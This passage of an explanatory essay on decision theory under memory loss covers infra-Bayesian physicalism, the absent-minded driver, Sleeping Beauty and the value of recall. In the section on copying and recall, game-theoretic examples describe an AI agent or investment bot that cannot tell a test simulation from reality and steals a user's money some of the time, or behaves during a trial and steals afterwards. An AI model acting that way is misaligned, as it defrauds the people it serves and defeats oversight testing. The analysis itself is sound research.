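&\text{(1)}\quad \theta \text{ gives weight only to triples with } y \in \alpha;\\
&\text{(2)}\quad \mathrm{pr}\bigl(\chi \cdot s_*\theta\bigr) \in \Theta \quad\text{for every function } s:\Gamma\to\Gamma.
\end{aligned}$$

In the second condition, $s_*$ moves the weight on each (*y*, α, *x*) to (*s*(*y*), α, *x*), χ deletes any weight that now breaks condition (1), and pr drops α from what remains. The condition requires that changing the outputs of programs in any way α permits, while leaving the physical history as it is, gives a result the original hypothesis still allows.

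Under one hypothesis, a lamp is on if a program outputs 1 and off if it outputs 0, with complete uncertainty about which output it gives. If the lamp is off, changing the output from 0 to 1 would conflict with the hypothesis, so α cannot contain both outputs. The world must therefore be running the program. Under a second hypothesis, the lamp is on whatever the output. Changing the output then never conflicts with the hypothesis, so α may contain both outputs, and the world may not be running the program.

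For intermediate cases with one two-valued program, Kosoy and Appel prove that the lowest probability that the world is running the program is the *total variation distance* between the physical distributions for its two outputs, which measures how little they overlap. If the lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, the distance is 0.6, so the program is running with probability at least 0.6.

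The calculation makes sense only if the agent is uncertain about the program's output. An agent that already knew the output could not compare the two cases, and the transform would count the program as running everywhere. Kosoy and Appel therefore say that ordinary probability is not enough for their purpose.

### An agent that looks for its own program

*G* is the agent's source code, and *G*(*h*) is the act it outputs given the history *h* of its past acts and observations. Kosoy told Filan (2022) in episode 14 of the AXRP podcast that a hypothesis predicts the agent will see a red room if the world it describes is running *G* with a red room as its input. To check this, the agent supposes that it would raise its left hand on seeing a red room, then that it would raise its right. If the hypothesis gives physically different worlds in the two cases, the world it describes contains the agent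 looking at a red room.

Hypotheses no longer mention an observer, so one in which physics changes whenever the camera goes black must now describe the camera in physical terms, and that description is long. A hypothesis can also gain from explaining why the agent exists, because the agent's choices don't affect a world that never runs *G*, and the agent can ignore such a world. Kosoy and Appel prove that their theory evaluates policies just as the dualistic one does when there is a fixed boundary and nothing else simulates the agent.

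Kosoy and Appel replace the translation from particles into pixels with a relation between particles and programs. They have good reasons to expect this relation to be simpler, since it gives no special place to one camera, but they have not yet proved that the method makes learning easier. Each hypothesis must still specify how programs relate to physics, and they have neither defined the simplicity prior that would measure the complexity this adds nor derived any bound on how fast their agent learns.

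Unusually, the theory gives no meaning to the number of copies with the same history, because a world either runs *G* on that history or doesn't. Kosoy defends this by asking when two copies become one. Two servers in separate rooms seem to run two copies of a program. It is less clear how many copies run on two servers side by side, on one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires. Copies with different histories do count separately, since they are runs on different inputs.

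This means that the absent-minded driver runs the same program on the same input at both exits if his memory at the second is exactly what it was at the first. The theory can represent that the program runs on that input, but not that it runs twice.

### Real and false memories

False memories need a special rule because someone might run *G* on a history that never happened, as Orseau and Ring's deceptive environments do. The obvious way to evaluate a policy, which is to suppose that *G* follows it on every history, would make the agent responsible for what it does in all such cases. The agent could then never rely on its memories, and it could not learn.

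Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent take responsibility for *G*(*h*) only when *h* is a *real memory*. The world must have run *G* on every earlier stage of the history, and each recorded act must be the one *G* outputs at that stage. Orseau and Ring gave their deterministic agent the second requirement as a test for forgeries. The first requirement also rules out a consistent history that someone invented from beginning to end.

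The continuity here is logical rather than physical, so an agent that goes under anaesthetic and later resumes from the same record has a real memory, whatever happened to its body in between. The rule excludes invented pasts, but if someone erases the last part of a record, the shorter record can also count as real, because the world did run *G* on every stage of it.

It also doesn't help the agent find out which kind of memory it has, because a real record and a perfect forgery give it the same input. The agent plans as if the record were real, and treats whatever a simulation does with a forged one as outside its control. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative, and a later revision of the theory still requires an uncorrupted memory for its formal guarantees.

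### The monotonicity principle

An agent of this kind defines its losses on computational universes and on which computations the world runs. It cannot define them on physical states, because each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, Φ. For example, an agent that wants paperclips chooses a model of physics in which "paperclip" is defined, and wants the world to run computations of that model that contain many paperclips. The agent can therefore care about things it never observes, but it cannot prefer a real paperclip to a simulated one.

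A stranger restriction is that the bridge transform can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. When the lamp was on regardless of the output, α could contain both outputs, but it could also contain just one. If α contains only 0, any change of output to 1 breaks condition (1), so χ deletes the weight and leaves an empty contribution, which belongs to every Θ. Kosoy and Appel want this asymmetry because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. If the agent wanted some program not to run, the worst case would always be that it was running anyway, whatever the agent did.

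They therefore require that running more computations never increases the loss. They call this the *monotonicity principle*. Suppose an agent cares only whether it experiences a red room or a green one. Its losses must satisfy

$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}),\; L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both}).$$

For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and another copy of itself can never be bad. In Kosoy and Appel's version of selfish loss, the loss depends only on the best-off copy. For agents that care about others, no additional world can be bad on balance, however much suffering it contains.

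Most people would reject this principle because they can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel share the worry and offer several replies. They find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists and need a theory of their own that predicts, for example, which of several copies "I" will be. Alternatively, the formalism may be wrong, or people who seem to prefer death to suffering may really be expressing doubt that death is the end, which would make their preferences consistent with the principle. The last reply is to accept the principle and its consequences. A year later, Kosoy still regarded the principle as the strongest objection to the theory.

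Kosoy told Filan about preliminary work applying infra-Bayesian physicalism to quantum mechanics, in which the universe measures every observable at once. Each observable separately follows the usual probabilities, and the agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about how they are correlated. The argument that this reproduces the normal predictions is based on the worst case, which under monotonicity is the one where the fewest computations run. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the interpretation, though it calls the underlying framework "still somewhat tentative".

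*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), which presents mathematics by Kosoy, removes the principle. It starts from beliefs about pairs (*y*, α) and rules out confidence in any output that the world hasn't computed. For example, a belief can include 7 × 9 = 63 only if something in the world depends on the answer, such as a calculator or 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. A new *conservative* bridge transform then keeps the cases in which α is as large as possible, along with whatever the requirement on beliefs adds to them. This roughly amounts to assuming that the world runs no more computations than its physics requires. An agent can now believe that a program isn't running and prefer that it not run, and a selfish agent can weigh its copies in many ways besides considering only the best-off one.

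Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar workaround in 2021 and expected it to damage the agent's ability to learn. The 2025 revision confirms part of this concern. If an agent knows nothing about a program's output and the physical world has only one possible state, the conservative transform implies that the program isn't running. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 0, the transform implies that the program is running. Ruling out other outputs has therefore introduced a new possibility, which could not happen under the original transform. Judging how much this matters requires a theory of learning for such agents, which the revision names as the largest remaining gap.

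### The first person as a starting point

*Perspective-based reasoning* rejects starting with a world and then finding the agent in it. *Anthropics and Embedded Agency* presents the view as three claims. First, thinking from a perspective is more basic than thinking about the world from no particular perspective. Second, a perspective is like an axiom, which a reasoner starts from and cannot analyse further. Third, a reasoner should not switch perspectives in the middle of an argument, just as one should not combine theorems from incompatible systems of axioms. These claims imply that "I am this particular person" has no probability, because "I" was not drawn from a set of candidates.

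The essay acknowledges that this view is close to dualism. Both take the division between agent and environment as given, and in neither does the agent model itself. The essay defends the similarity, and even presents it as a welcome result that physics cannot explain the observer in quantum mechanics. Kosoy instead hopes for a description of quantum mechanics in which observers have no special place.

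Perry's shopper and the three robots both support part of this view, and it partly applies to infra-Bayesian physicalism too. The hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism mention no observer, but the agent needs to know that *G* is its own code before it can use them. Which computations a world runs also depends partly on what the agent already knows, because the transform treats any fact the agent is certain of as physically settled. Kosoy and Appel answer that the agent is part of the world, so a fact it has learned is recorded there, but they leave open whether this makes it objective which computations a world runs.

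Still, an outsider can read source code, and two people can agree about whether a world runs it. The theory's first-person element is therefore much smaller than an unanalysable perspective. The two views differ most clearly over Lewis's gods. If both gods run the same program on the same input, a physicalist of Kosoy's kind holds that there is no further fact about which one is thinking. A perspective-based reasoner holds that each god's "I" is already fixed, and that it makes no sense for a god to ask how likely he is to be the one on the tallest mountain.

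One reason to resist the second answer is that embedded agents can be copied, repaired and damaged, and an agent that cannot analyse its own perspective has difficulty planning for these events. Memory loss raises the same difficulty. The absent-minded driver would pay to know which exit he is at. If the possible answers have no probabilities, he can work out how much to pay only by returning to the plan he made in the bar.

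## Decision problems in which the agent forgets

The driver can plan in the bar without working out what he will believe at an exit, because a decision tree describes the whole night from outside his point of view. The tree shows the exits in their true order and represents his forgetting only by placing them in the same information set. Piccione and Rubinstein represent all forgetting this way.

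This is convenient, but it rules out some ordinary kinds of forgetting, because information sets divide the decision points into groups that do not overlap. If the second exit looks to the driver as though it might be the first, the first must also look as though it might be the second. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that forgetting can be one-sided. A driver might be certain where he is at the first exit, but at the second think there is a 10% chance that he is at the first. They think that such cases, and agents that partly forget their own policy, need a new framework. In a standard tree the agent may forget everything that has happened to it, but it always knows the tree and the policy it is following.

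### Three ways to lose perfect recall

*Conditional Recall* cites a result by Ritzberger that splits perfect recall into three independent requirements: the agent never forgets what it knew, never forgets what it did, and can always tell past, present and future apart. In the trees below, square brackets mark the agent's decision points, and points with the same label belong to the same information set.

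Suppose a man sees a fair coin land and can then choose to stop or go on. If he goes on, someone later asks him how the coin landed, and by then he has forgotten.

```
heads: [sees heads] -- stop ---> 2
                    -- go on --> [asked] -- "heads" --> 3

-- "tails" --> 0

tails: [sees tails] -- stop ---> 0
                    -- go on --> [asked] -- "heads" --> 0

-- "tails" --> 3
```

With a working memory he would always go on and get 3. Without one, his best policy is to stop on heads, go on after tails, and answer "tails", which gives him 2.5 on average. Because he goes on only after tails, his earlier choice serves as a memory and his answer is always correct, but he gets only 2 when the coin lands heads. Piccione and Rubinstein use a tree of this shape to show that forgetting what one knew can create a temptation to abandon the plan. When he has just seen heads, he would rather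 go on and answer "heads", but by the time he has to answer, he will have forgotten how the coin landed.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty shoot-out to illustrate an agent forgetting its own action. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, when she no longer remembers her first choice. She can shoot properly only if the two choices match.

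```
[before whistle] -- left ---> [at the ball] -- left ---> shot to the left

-- right --> failed shot
                 -- right --> [at the ball] -- left ---> failed shot

-- right --> shot to the right
```

Without a goalkeeper, this forgetting would not hurt her, because she could adopt the policy "left both times" and infer from it what she had done. The goalkeeper makes the forgetting a problem, because she now needs to be unpredictable. If she always shoots left, he jumps left. If she tosses a coin at each point, half her attempts fail because her two choices differ, and she would do better to settle on one side. No pair of policies is stable, so the game has no Nash equilibrium, although every finite game with perfect recall has one.

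The driver's own tree shows what it is to lose track of before and after.

```
[an exit] -- leave -----> 0
          -- continue --> [an exit] -- leave -----> 4
                                    -- continue --> 1
```

An agent can also lose track of the order in which it reaches two information sets, even when it can tell them apart. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's decision trees, chance determines which of two information sets the agent reaches first, and when the agent reaches either one, it does not know whether it has already visited the other.

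Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) prove that every decision problem without absentmindedness has an equivalent in which the agent forgets only what he did, not what he knew, though the new tree may be exponentially larger. For example, suppose the man with the coin chooses his answer before the coin lands and then forgets which answer he chose. He still sees the coin and decides whether to go on. His policies and payoffs are unchanged, but he now forgets only his own act. This conversion does not work for problems with absentmindedness, which also changes what a good policy looks like.

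### The best plan for the driver

Let *p* be the probability that the driver continues at each exit. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1 − *p*, gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected utility is

$$0\cdot(1-p) + 4\,p(1-p) + 1\cdot p^2 \;=\; 4p - 3p^2.$$

The expected payoff is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. The driver then reaches the disastrous area a third of the time, home two ninths of the time and the motel four ninths of the time. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is nearly as good, with an expected payoff of 1.25. Always exiting yields 0, and never exiting yields 1. These results don't depend on what he should believe about where he is when he reaches an exit, which is a separate and more disputed question.

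The driver has to toss the coin at each exit. If he instead tosses it once in the bar to choose between "always leave" and "always continue", he never gets home, because he does the same thing at both exits. His payoff is then 0 or 1, so his average cannot exceed 1 however he weights the coin.

An agent with perfect recall can achieve the same range of probabilities over outcomes whether it chooses at random among complete fixed policies at the start (a *mixed strategy*) or randomises separately at each information set (a *behavioural strategy*). This is Kuhn's theorem, and it fails without perfect recall, when each method can produce probabilities that the other cannot. The driver can get home with probability 2/9 by randomising at the exits, but not by choosing at random among fixed policies in the bar. The shooter, by contrast, could toss one coin in advance and shoot left half the time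 and right half the time without a single failed shot, which she cannot do by randomising separately at each point. The shoot-out has an equilibrium if she may toss that coin. But she would have to remember the result until she kicked, and Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed strategies because they would restore a form of the memory that she is supposed to lack.

Piccione and Rubinstein give a short proof, which they credit to Isbell, that a lone agent gains from randomising only if it is absentminded. The probability of a complete history is a product with one factor for each move. If no history passes through an information set twice, each product contains at most one of the probabilities used at that set, so expected utility is a linear function of them. A linear function reaches its maximum at an extreme point, and here the extreme points are the definite acts. The agent can therefore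 replace its lotteries with definite acts, one information set at a time, without lowering its expected utility. The driver can pass through the same set twice, so his expected utility contains a *p*² term and peaks at a value of *p* between 0 and 1.

The converse also holds in a limited sense. For any tree with absentmindedness, one can choose utilities so that randomising beats every fixed policy. Assigning 1 to a history that needs two different acts at the same information set, and 0 to all the others, is enough. Tewolde and colleagues also show how to build a tree whose expected utility is any given polynomial. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximising polynomials, which can be very hard.

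### Forgetting and being copied

An agent that meets the same situation twice without knowing it need not have forgotten anything. There may simply be two of it. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, work through a variant of an example by Kovařík and colleagues. An AI agent handles a user's money and can invest it, for a utility of 1, or steal it, for a utility of 3. The user first runs the agent once in a simulation. If it steals there, it never gets the real money and its utility is 0. The agent cannot tell the simulation from reality, so it steals with the same probability *p* each time it has to choose, and its expected utility is

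$$(1-p)^2 + 3p(1-p) \;=\; 1 + p - 2p^2.$$

The agent's expected payoff is highest at *p* = 1/4, where it is 1.125. This problem is the same as the driver's, but with a payoff of 3 for getting home. Stealing in the simulation corresponds to taking the first exit, stealing in reality to taking the second, and investing both times to ending up at the motel.

One can describe the case as a single agent that does not remember the simulation, or as a team of two players with the same goal, one acting in the simulation and the other in reality. The team description matches the original problem only under two conditions. First, someone must assign the roles at random and keep the assignment secret, since otherwise the simulated player would invest, the real one would steal, and the team would get 3. Second, both players must follow the same policy. If they could agree that one always invests and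 the other always steals, the theft would succeed half the time and the team would average 1.5.

Under both conditions, the team's problem has the same solution as the absentminded agent's. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no sharp distinction between being absentminded, being several copies of one agent, and being one of several symmetric agents who act alike. This seems right for choosing a policy in advance, since the formula is the same in each case. It leaves open whether an agent should reason about its own past act in the same way as about a copy's act.

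### How much a few memory states can do

The driver remembers nothing about his trip, whereas most agents remember something. Hellman and Cover (1970), in *Learning with Finite Memory*, calculated how well an agent can do if it has to compress everything it has seen into one of *m* memory states. The agent watches an endless series of independent observations and must say which of two hypotheses is producing them. After each observation it moves to a new state by a fixed rule, which may involve chance but depends only on the old state and the latest observation. Its answer depends only on the state it is in. Hellman and Cover show that the long-run probability of error can come as close as one likes to

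$$P^* = \frac{2\sqrt{\pi_0\pi_1\gamma^{\,m-1}} - 1}{\gamma^{\,m-1} - 1},$$

but can never be lower. Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ are the prior probabilities of the hypotheses. For each possible observation one can ask how many times likelier it is under the first hypothesis than under the second, and γ is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. The formula applies as long as $\gamma^{m-1}$ is at least as large as the prior odds in favour of either hypothesis. At the edge of that range, it gives exactly the error of an agent that ignores the data and names the likelier hypothesis.

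Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, with each bias equally likely beforehand. Heads favours the first hypothesis by a factor of 1.5 and tails favours the second by the same factor, so γ = 1.5 ÷ (1/1.5) = 2.25. With equal priors the formula simplifies to

$$P^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{(m-1)/2} + 1} = \frac{1}{1.5^{\,m-1} + 1}.$$

Two states give an error of 1/2.5 = 0.4. An agent that guesses from a single toss is also wrong 40% of the time, so an agent with two memory states gains nothing from watching forever. Five states give an error of 1/6.0625, or about 0.165, and thirteen states are enough for an error below 1%.

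A simple machine confirms the figure for five states. The states form a row, and the agent moves one step up on heads and one step down on tails. It spends much of its time near the middle, and if it guesses at random in the middle state, it is wrong about 27% of the time overall. The agent does better if it leaves an end state only with some tiny probability when the coin lands against it, because it then spends nearly all its time at one end or the other. If the coin favours heads, each step towards the top is 1.5 times as likely as the step back, and four steps separate the ends, so the agent spends 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.06 times as long at the top as at the bottom. As the probability of leaving an end state shrinks, the error approaches 1/6.06, as the formula requires. It never reaches that value, because an agent that never left an end state would be stuck with whichever answer it reached first.

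Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) explain the general form of this solution in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*. The agent changes state only on the observations that favour one hypothesis most strongly, and it rarely leaves an extreme state once it has reached one. This is nearly the best use of a small memory.

The result depends on the agent not knowing how long it has been watching. *Deterministic Finite-Memory Bias Estimation* (2022) credits Cover with a four-state machine from 1969 whose rule changes with time and whose error goes to zero as the observations continue. Berg and colleagues report that, with such a rule, even three states can make the error arbitrarily small. They regard such results as absurd because the number of states doesn't include the memory needed to keep time. Counting *n* observations takes on the order of log *n* bits.

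Without a clock, the agent keeps returning to the same memory states, so it is absentminded and can gain from randomising, just as the driver does. Hellman and Cover (1971), in *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, prove that for any number of states *m* there are problems in which every deterministic *m*-state machine does hardly better than guessing, while a randomised two-state machine is almost always right. With a clock, the agent is never at the same step twice, so Isbell's argument applies. Accordingly, Berg and colleagues note that the best rule is deterministic when rules may vary with time.

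### What recall is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a player loses by forgetting. The paper restores perfect recall by splitting each information set just enough that all the points in each resulting set share the same experience. The player regains what it once knew and did, but learns nothing that it never observed. The *value of recall* is the player's utility with perfect recall divided by its utility without it. A driver with perfect recall gets home every time, for a payoff of 4, compared with 4/3 without it, so his value of recall is 3.

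For a lone agent that follows its best policy, the value of recall is never below 1, because an agent can ignore what it remembers. Berker and colleagues show that it is exactly 1 in any problem with neither absentmindedness nor chance moves, such as that of the shooter without a goalkeeper. Either feature alone can make the value arbitrarily large. In one of their examples, Lenny must choose left in the first half of *n* rounds and right in the second half, but his memory resets after every round. His best policy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, while with perfect recall he would always succeed. In another, Dory sees which of *n* equally likely options chance has picked and must name it twice, but she forgets it before the second time. She succeeds with probability 1/*n*, compared with 1 under perfect recall.

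They also give an upper bound for problems with absentmindedness and no chance moves. It uses the highest probability with which the agent can reach each outcome, which it achieves by mixing its acts in the proportions the outcome requires. The driver's way home needs one "continue" and one "leave" from the same information set, so he can reach home with probability at most ½ × ½ = ¼. The bound is the highest payoff divided by the highest expected payoff the agent can get from a single outcome. For the driver that is 4 ÷ 1 = 4, somewhat above the true value of 3, because his best policy also gets some of its expected payoff from the motel. In Lenny's case the bound is exact.

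Memory is guaranteed never to hurt a lone agent only if the agent picks its whole policy at once. Berker and colleagues describe an agent that moves left or right twice and does best by going left both times. If it remembers its first move, it can get stuck with a bad plan, which is to go right first and then do the opposite of its first move. No single change improves this plan. If the agent changed only its first move to left, it would then go right, which is a poor second move. Changing that second move alone makes no difference because the agent never goes left first. Without memory, it cannot get stuck like this. The problem seems to come from judging one act at a time rather than from memory, and a stricter test that makes the agent consider points it does not expect to reach rules out the bad plan.

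When other players are involved, perfect recall can harm everyone. In Berker and colleagues' main example, Alice considers trusting a little money to an investment bot called Bobble, starting with a free trial. If Bobble misbehaves in the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it misbehaves later, it steals the money. A Bobble that cannot remember whether the trial is over does best to behave throughout, since misbehaving would probably get it caught in the trial. Knowing this, Alice trusts it and both of them profit. A Bobble with perfect recall would behave in the trial and steal afterwards, so Alice doesn't trust it and both get almost nothing. Berker and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large for both players. The agent in the simulation example is in much the same position as the forgetful Bobble, although its payoffs still make it worth stealing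 a quarter of the time.

Forgetting can also save resources. A poker program that discards unimportant details of earlier rounds can model the current round in more detail, and Tewolde and colleagues note that such abstractions were a key component of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em. This doesn't conflict with the result for lone agents, which assumes that memory uses no resources.

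### Choosing to forget

An agent may want to forget if forgetting can make it more trustworthy. *Conditional Recall* models this with an imaginary pill. A player may take the pill once, which merges some information sets that the player would otherwise tell apart. The player remembers taking the pill, and the other players see this happen.

A shopkeeper example, which the paper takes from Wei Dai, shows how this can pay. The same customer comes in on two days and wants one item each day. The most he would pay is the same on both days, and the shopkeeper knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shopkeeper remembers the first day, he charges 0.3, then 0.6 on the second day if the customer bought and 0.3 again if he did not. The customer foresees the higher price. He therefore buys on the first day only if the item is worth at least 0.6 to him, since at exactly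 0.6 he gains 0.3 in total whether he buys at once or waits. The shopkeeper's expected revenue is

$$0.4 \times (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.45.$$

If the shopkeeper forgets the customer overnight, he charges 0.5 on both days. Buying on the first day can't affect the second day's price, so the customer buys whenever the item is worth at least 0.5 to him, and the expected revenue is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Forgetting substitutes for a binding promise to ignore the first sale, which would earn the shopkeeper the same revenue.

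Sometimes forgetting helps only if a group does it together. In another example, a gang extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, so that later owners will think it is reckless and offer more. If only one owner forgets the earlier murders, he gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners take the memory-erasing pill together in front of the gang, killing one of them no longer gives it a reputation, and there is an equilibrium in which it accepts low offers.

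*Conditional Recall* claims that such mechanisms strictly dominate solutions that assume perfect recall. Its examples support a weaker claim, since several show only that one favourable equilibrium exists, and it offers no general theorem about when forgetting helps. The examples also depend on the other players being sure that the forgetting is real. People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, and a program might keep a hidden copy. The paper proposes running programs in *trusted execution environments*, which are sealed areas of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code is running inside, including code that deletes what it has learned. It concedes that attackers have extracted secrets from such hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns.

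## What to believe about one's position after memory loss

A player who has taken a memory-erasing pill still has to believe something about what happened before, and so does the driver when he reaches an exit. The standard Bayesian rule for changing beliefs doesn't help them. Under this rule, *conditioning*, an agent who learns *E* moves from her old probabilities $P_0$ to

$$P_1(H) = P_0(H \mid E).$$

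An agent who conditions on evidence *E* rules out every world in which *E* is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to one. If she was already certain of *H*, then *H* holds in all the remaining worlds, so conditioning can never lower a certainty, as forgetting does. Halpern (2004), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, gives the example of an agent who sees a fair coin land heads and later remembers the toss but not the result. Her probability for heads falls from 1 to 1/2, a change that conditioning on new evidence could not produce. The case also violates *Reflection*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that an agent's present beliefs should agree with those she expects to have later. If she knows while looking at the coin that she will have forgotten the result in a year, she has no reason to lower her confidence now.

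Even an agent with perfect memory has to give up certainties about the time, since someone who is sure that it is noon must stop being sure a minute later. Schwarz therefore calls conditioning clearly inadequate for self-locating beliefs. He and Chris Meacham arrived at a replacement in which the agent first moves the probability of each position to the one that follows it, and then conditions on what she has learned. This accounts for the passage of time, but it still starts from the beliefs she had a moment ago, which a forgetful agent may have lost.

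### A traveller who has forgotten nothing

An agent may have to give up a certainty even if nobody has touched her memory. Arntzenius, in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003), describes a traveller to Shangri-La, where the law admits only people who will no longer know, once inside, which path they took. The traveller and the guardians agree to let a fair coin decide his route, with heads sending him by the mountains and tails by the sea. If he comes by the sea, the guardians will replace his memories of the journey with false memories of the mountains as he enters. If he comes by the mountains, they will leave his memories alone.

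If the coin lands heads, the traveller takes the mountain road, sees the mountains and is certain of heads. He enters Shangri-La with all his memories intact and accurate. But he would have the same memories if he had taken the road by the sea, so he can no longer use them to work out which way he came, and Arntzenius concludes that his probability for heads should fall to 1/2. This violates conditioning, because he loses a certainty, and Reflection, because he can foresee the loss while still on the mountain road.

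The size of the drop depends on how likely the replacement was. If the guardians' device works on sea travellers only with probability *q*, then someone who remembers mountains should believe in heads to degree

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + q/2} = \frac{1}{1+q}.$$

This is 1/2 when *q* = 1 and about 0.91 when *q* = 0.1. Arntzenius notes that the same calculation works for unreliable devices on both paths if one knows the chance of each set of memories on each path.

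Van Fraassen suggested to Arntzenius that the traveller should indeed violate conditioning but not Reflection, because his belief about the coin should become completely vague when he arrives. Arntzenius answered with a second traveller, who never looks out of the window and is not affected by the device. His degree of belief in heads stays at 1/2 throughout the journey. Both travellers end up knowing only that someone tossed a fair coin, so it would be odd if one of them had to have a vague belief because he had looked out of the window.

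Schwarz disagrees with Arntzenius more deeply. In *What if I went by the Sea?* he considers a traveller who came by the sea. The guardians replace this traveller's memories but leave his belief about the path unchanged. He knows that he would remember mountains either way, so Schwarz thinks he should disregard the memories and keep believing that he came by the sea. By the same reasoning, the mountain traveller could remain certain of heads. In *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Schwarz asks whether belief should fit only the evidence one has now, or also the evidence one had before.

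His first case is persuasive because the surviving belief is evidence of which path the traveller took. He also describes a version in which the guardians implant that belief in the sea traveller just before he enters. The two travellers then arrive in the same state of mind, so anyone who thinks the mountain traveller should stay certain must appeal to a past that the traveller can't distinguish from the alternative. Arntzenius's answer seems more usable for an agent that has to act on what is in its memory.

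### Two rules for Sleeping Beauty

The traveller doesn't know which history is actual but knows that he has just arrived, whereas an absentminded agent may be unsure of both her history and her place in it. The standard example is the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga adapted from Piccione and Rubinstein in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

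There are two main answers, 1/3 and 1/2, and each comes from a general rule. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, state both rules for any decision tree with a single agent. Let the agent follow policy *b* and find herself in information set *I*, and write *p*(*h* | *b*) for the probability that she reaches decision point *h*. *Thirding* weights each possible position by the expected number of visits to it:

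$$P_{\text{third}}(h \mid I) = \frac{p(h \mid b)}{\sum_{h' \in I} p(h' \mid b)}.$$

The sum is the expected number of visits to *I*, which can be greater than one. *Double halfing* first weights whole histories by their probability, then divides each history's weight equally among the matching positions in it. If *n*(*z*) is the number of points of *I* on the complete history *z*, and *p*(*I* | *b*) is the probability of reaching *I* at least once, then

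$$P_{\text{half}}(h \mid I) = \frac{1}{p(I \mid b)} \sum_{z \text{ through } h} \frac{p(z \mid b)}{n(z)}.$$

Some authors call thirding the self-indication assumption (SIA), and double halfing is a form of the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The two rules agree when there is no absentmindedness, because then no history passes through *I* twice.

Beauty has three possible positions: Monday after heads, Monday after tails and Tuesday after tails. She reaches each with probability 1/2, so the expected number of wakings is 3/2. Thirding divides 1/2 by 3/2, which gives each position a probability of 1/3. Double halfing gives the heads position 1/2 and splits the other 1/2 between the two tails positions.

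The driver who continues with probability 2/3 is certain to reach the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3. He expects to visit 5/3 exits, so thirding gives the first exit a probability of 1 ÷ 5/3 = 3/5. Under double halfing, the history that ends in the disastrous area has probability 1/3 and contains only the first exit. The other two histories have a total probability of 2/3, which is split equally between the two exits because each history contains both. The first exit therefore gets 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

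| | Thirding | Double halfing |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty: Monday, heads | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Beauty: Monday, tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Beauty: Tuesday, tails | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Driver: first exit | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| Driver: second exit | 2/5 | 1/3 |

Double halfing is called "double" because Beauty also gives heads a probability of 1/2 after someone tells her that it is Monday. Her information set then contains only the two Monday wakings, one on each history, so the rule again gives 1/2. David Lewis also answered 1/2 to the original question, but he had Beauty condition on its being Monday, which raises the probability of heads to 2/3.

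### Memory as a local state

Halpern examines the problem in a model that computer scientists developed for systems of interacting machines. At each moment, each agent has a *local state*, which contains all the information available to it. The environment's state contains everything else that is relevant. Together these states form the *global state*. A *run* specifies the global state at every time, so it describes one complete way things could go. A *system* is a set of runs, and a *point* is a run together with a time. A run resembles an ordinary possible world, and a point resembles one of Lewis's centred worlds, except that a point picks out a time but not an individual.

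An agent can't distinguish two points if its local state is the same at both. The simplest system for the Sleeping Beauty problem has two runs. The table gives Beauty's local state at each time.

| | time 0 | time 1 | time 2 | time 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | before | awake | after | |
| tails | before | awake | awake | after |

Forgetting and lacking a clock are separate features of a system. An agent forgets when its local state loses information it held earlier. It lacks a clock when its local state can be the same at two different times, as Beauty's is at times 1 and 2 of the tails run. Halpern calls a system *synchronous* if an agent's local state always determines the time. An agent can forget even in a synchronous system, as does the woman who forgets how the coin landed but knows the date.

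Halpern points out that the same table also fits an agent who has forgotten nothing but doesn't notice time passing, so that one moment of waiting feels the same to her as two. He concludes that the real source of trouble in Sleeping Beauty is the lack of a clock. This conclusion depends partly on his definition of perfect recall, which requires an agent to remember the sequence of local states she has been in but ignores immediate repetitions. Neither agent has perfect recall by Piccione and Rubinstein's definition, because one history passes through the same information set twice.

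Still, the distinction explains why there are two rules for belief. The theorist starts with probabilities for runs and needs probabilities for points. In a synchronous system, all the points that an agent can't tell apart occur at the same time, so at most one lies on any run. The theorist can therefore give each point the probability of its run, and the agent then conditions on the points she considers possible. This makes the forgetful woman's probability for heads 1/2, which is undisputed.

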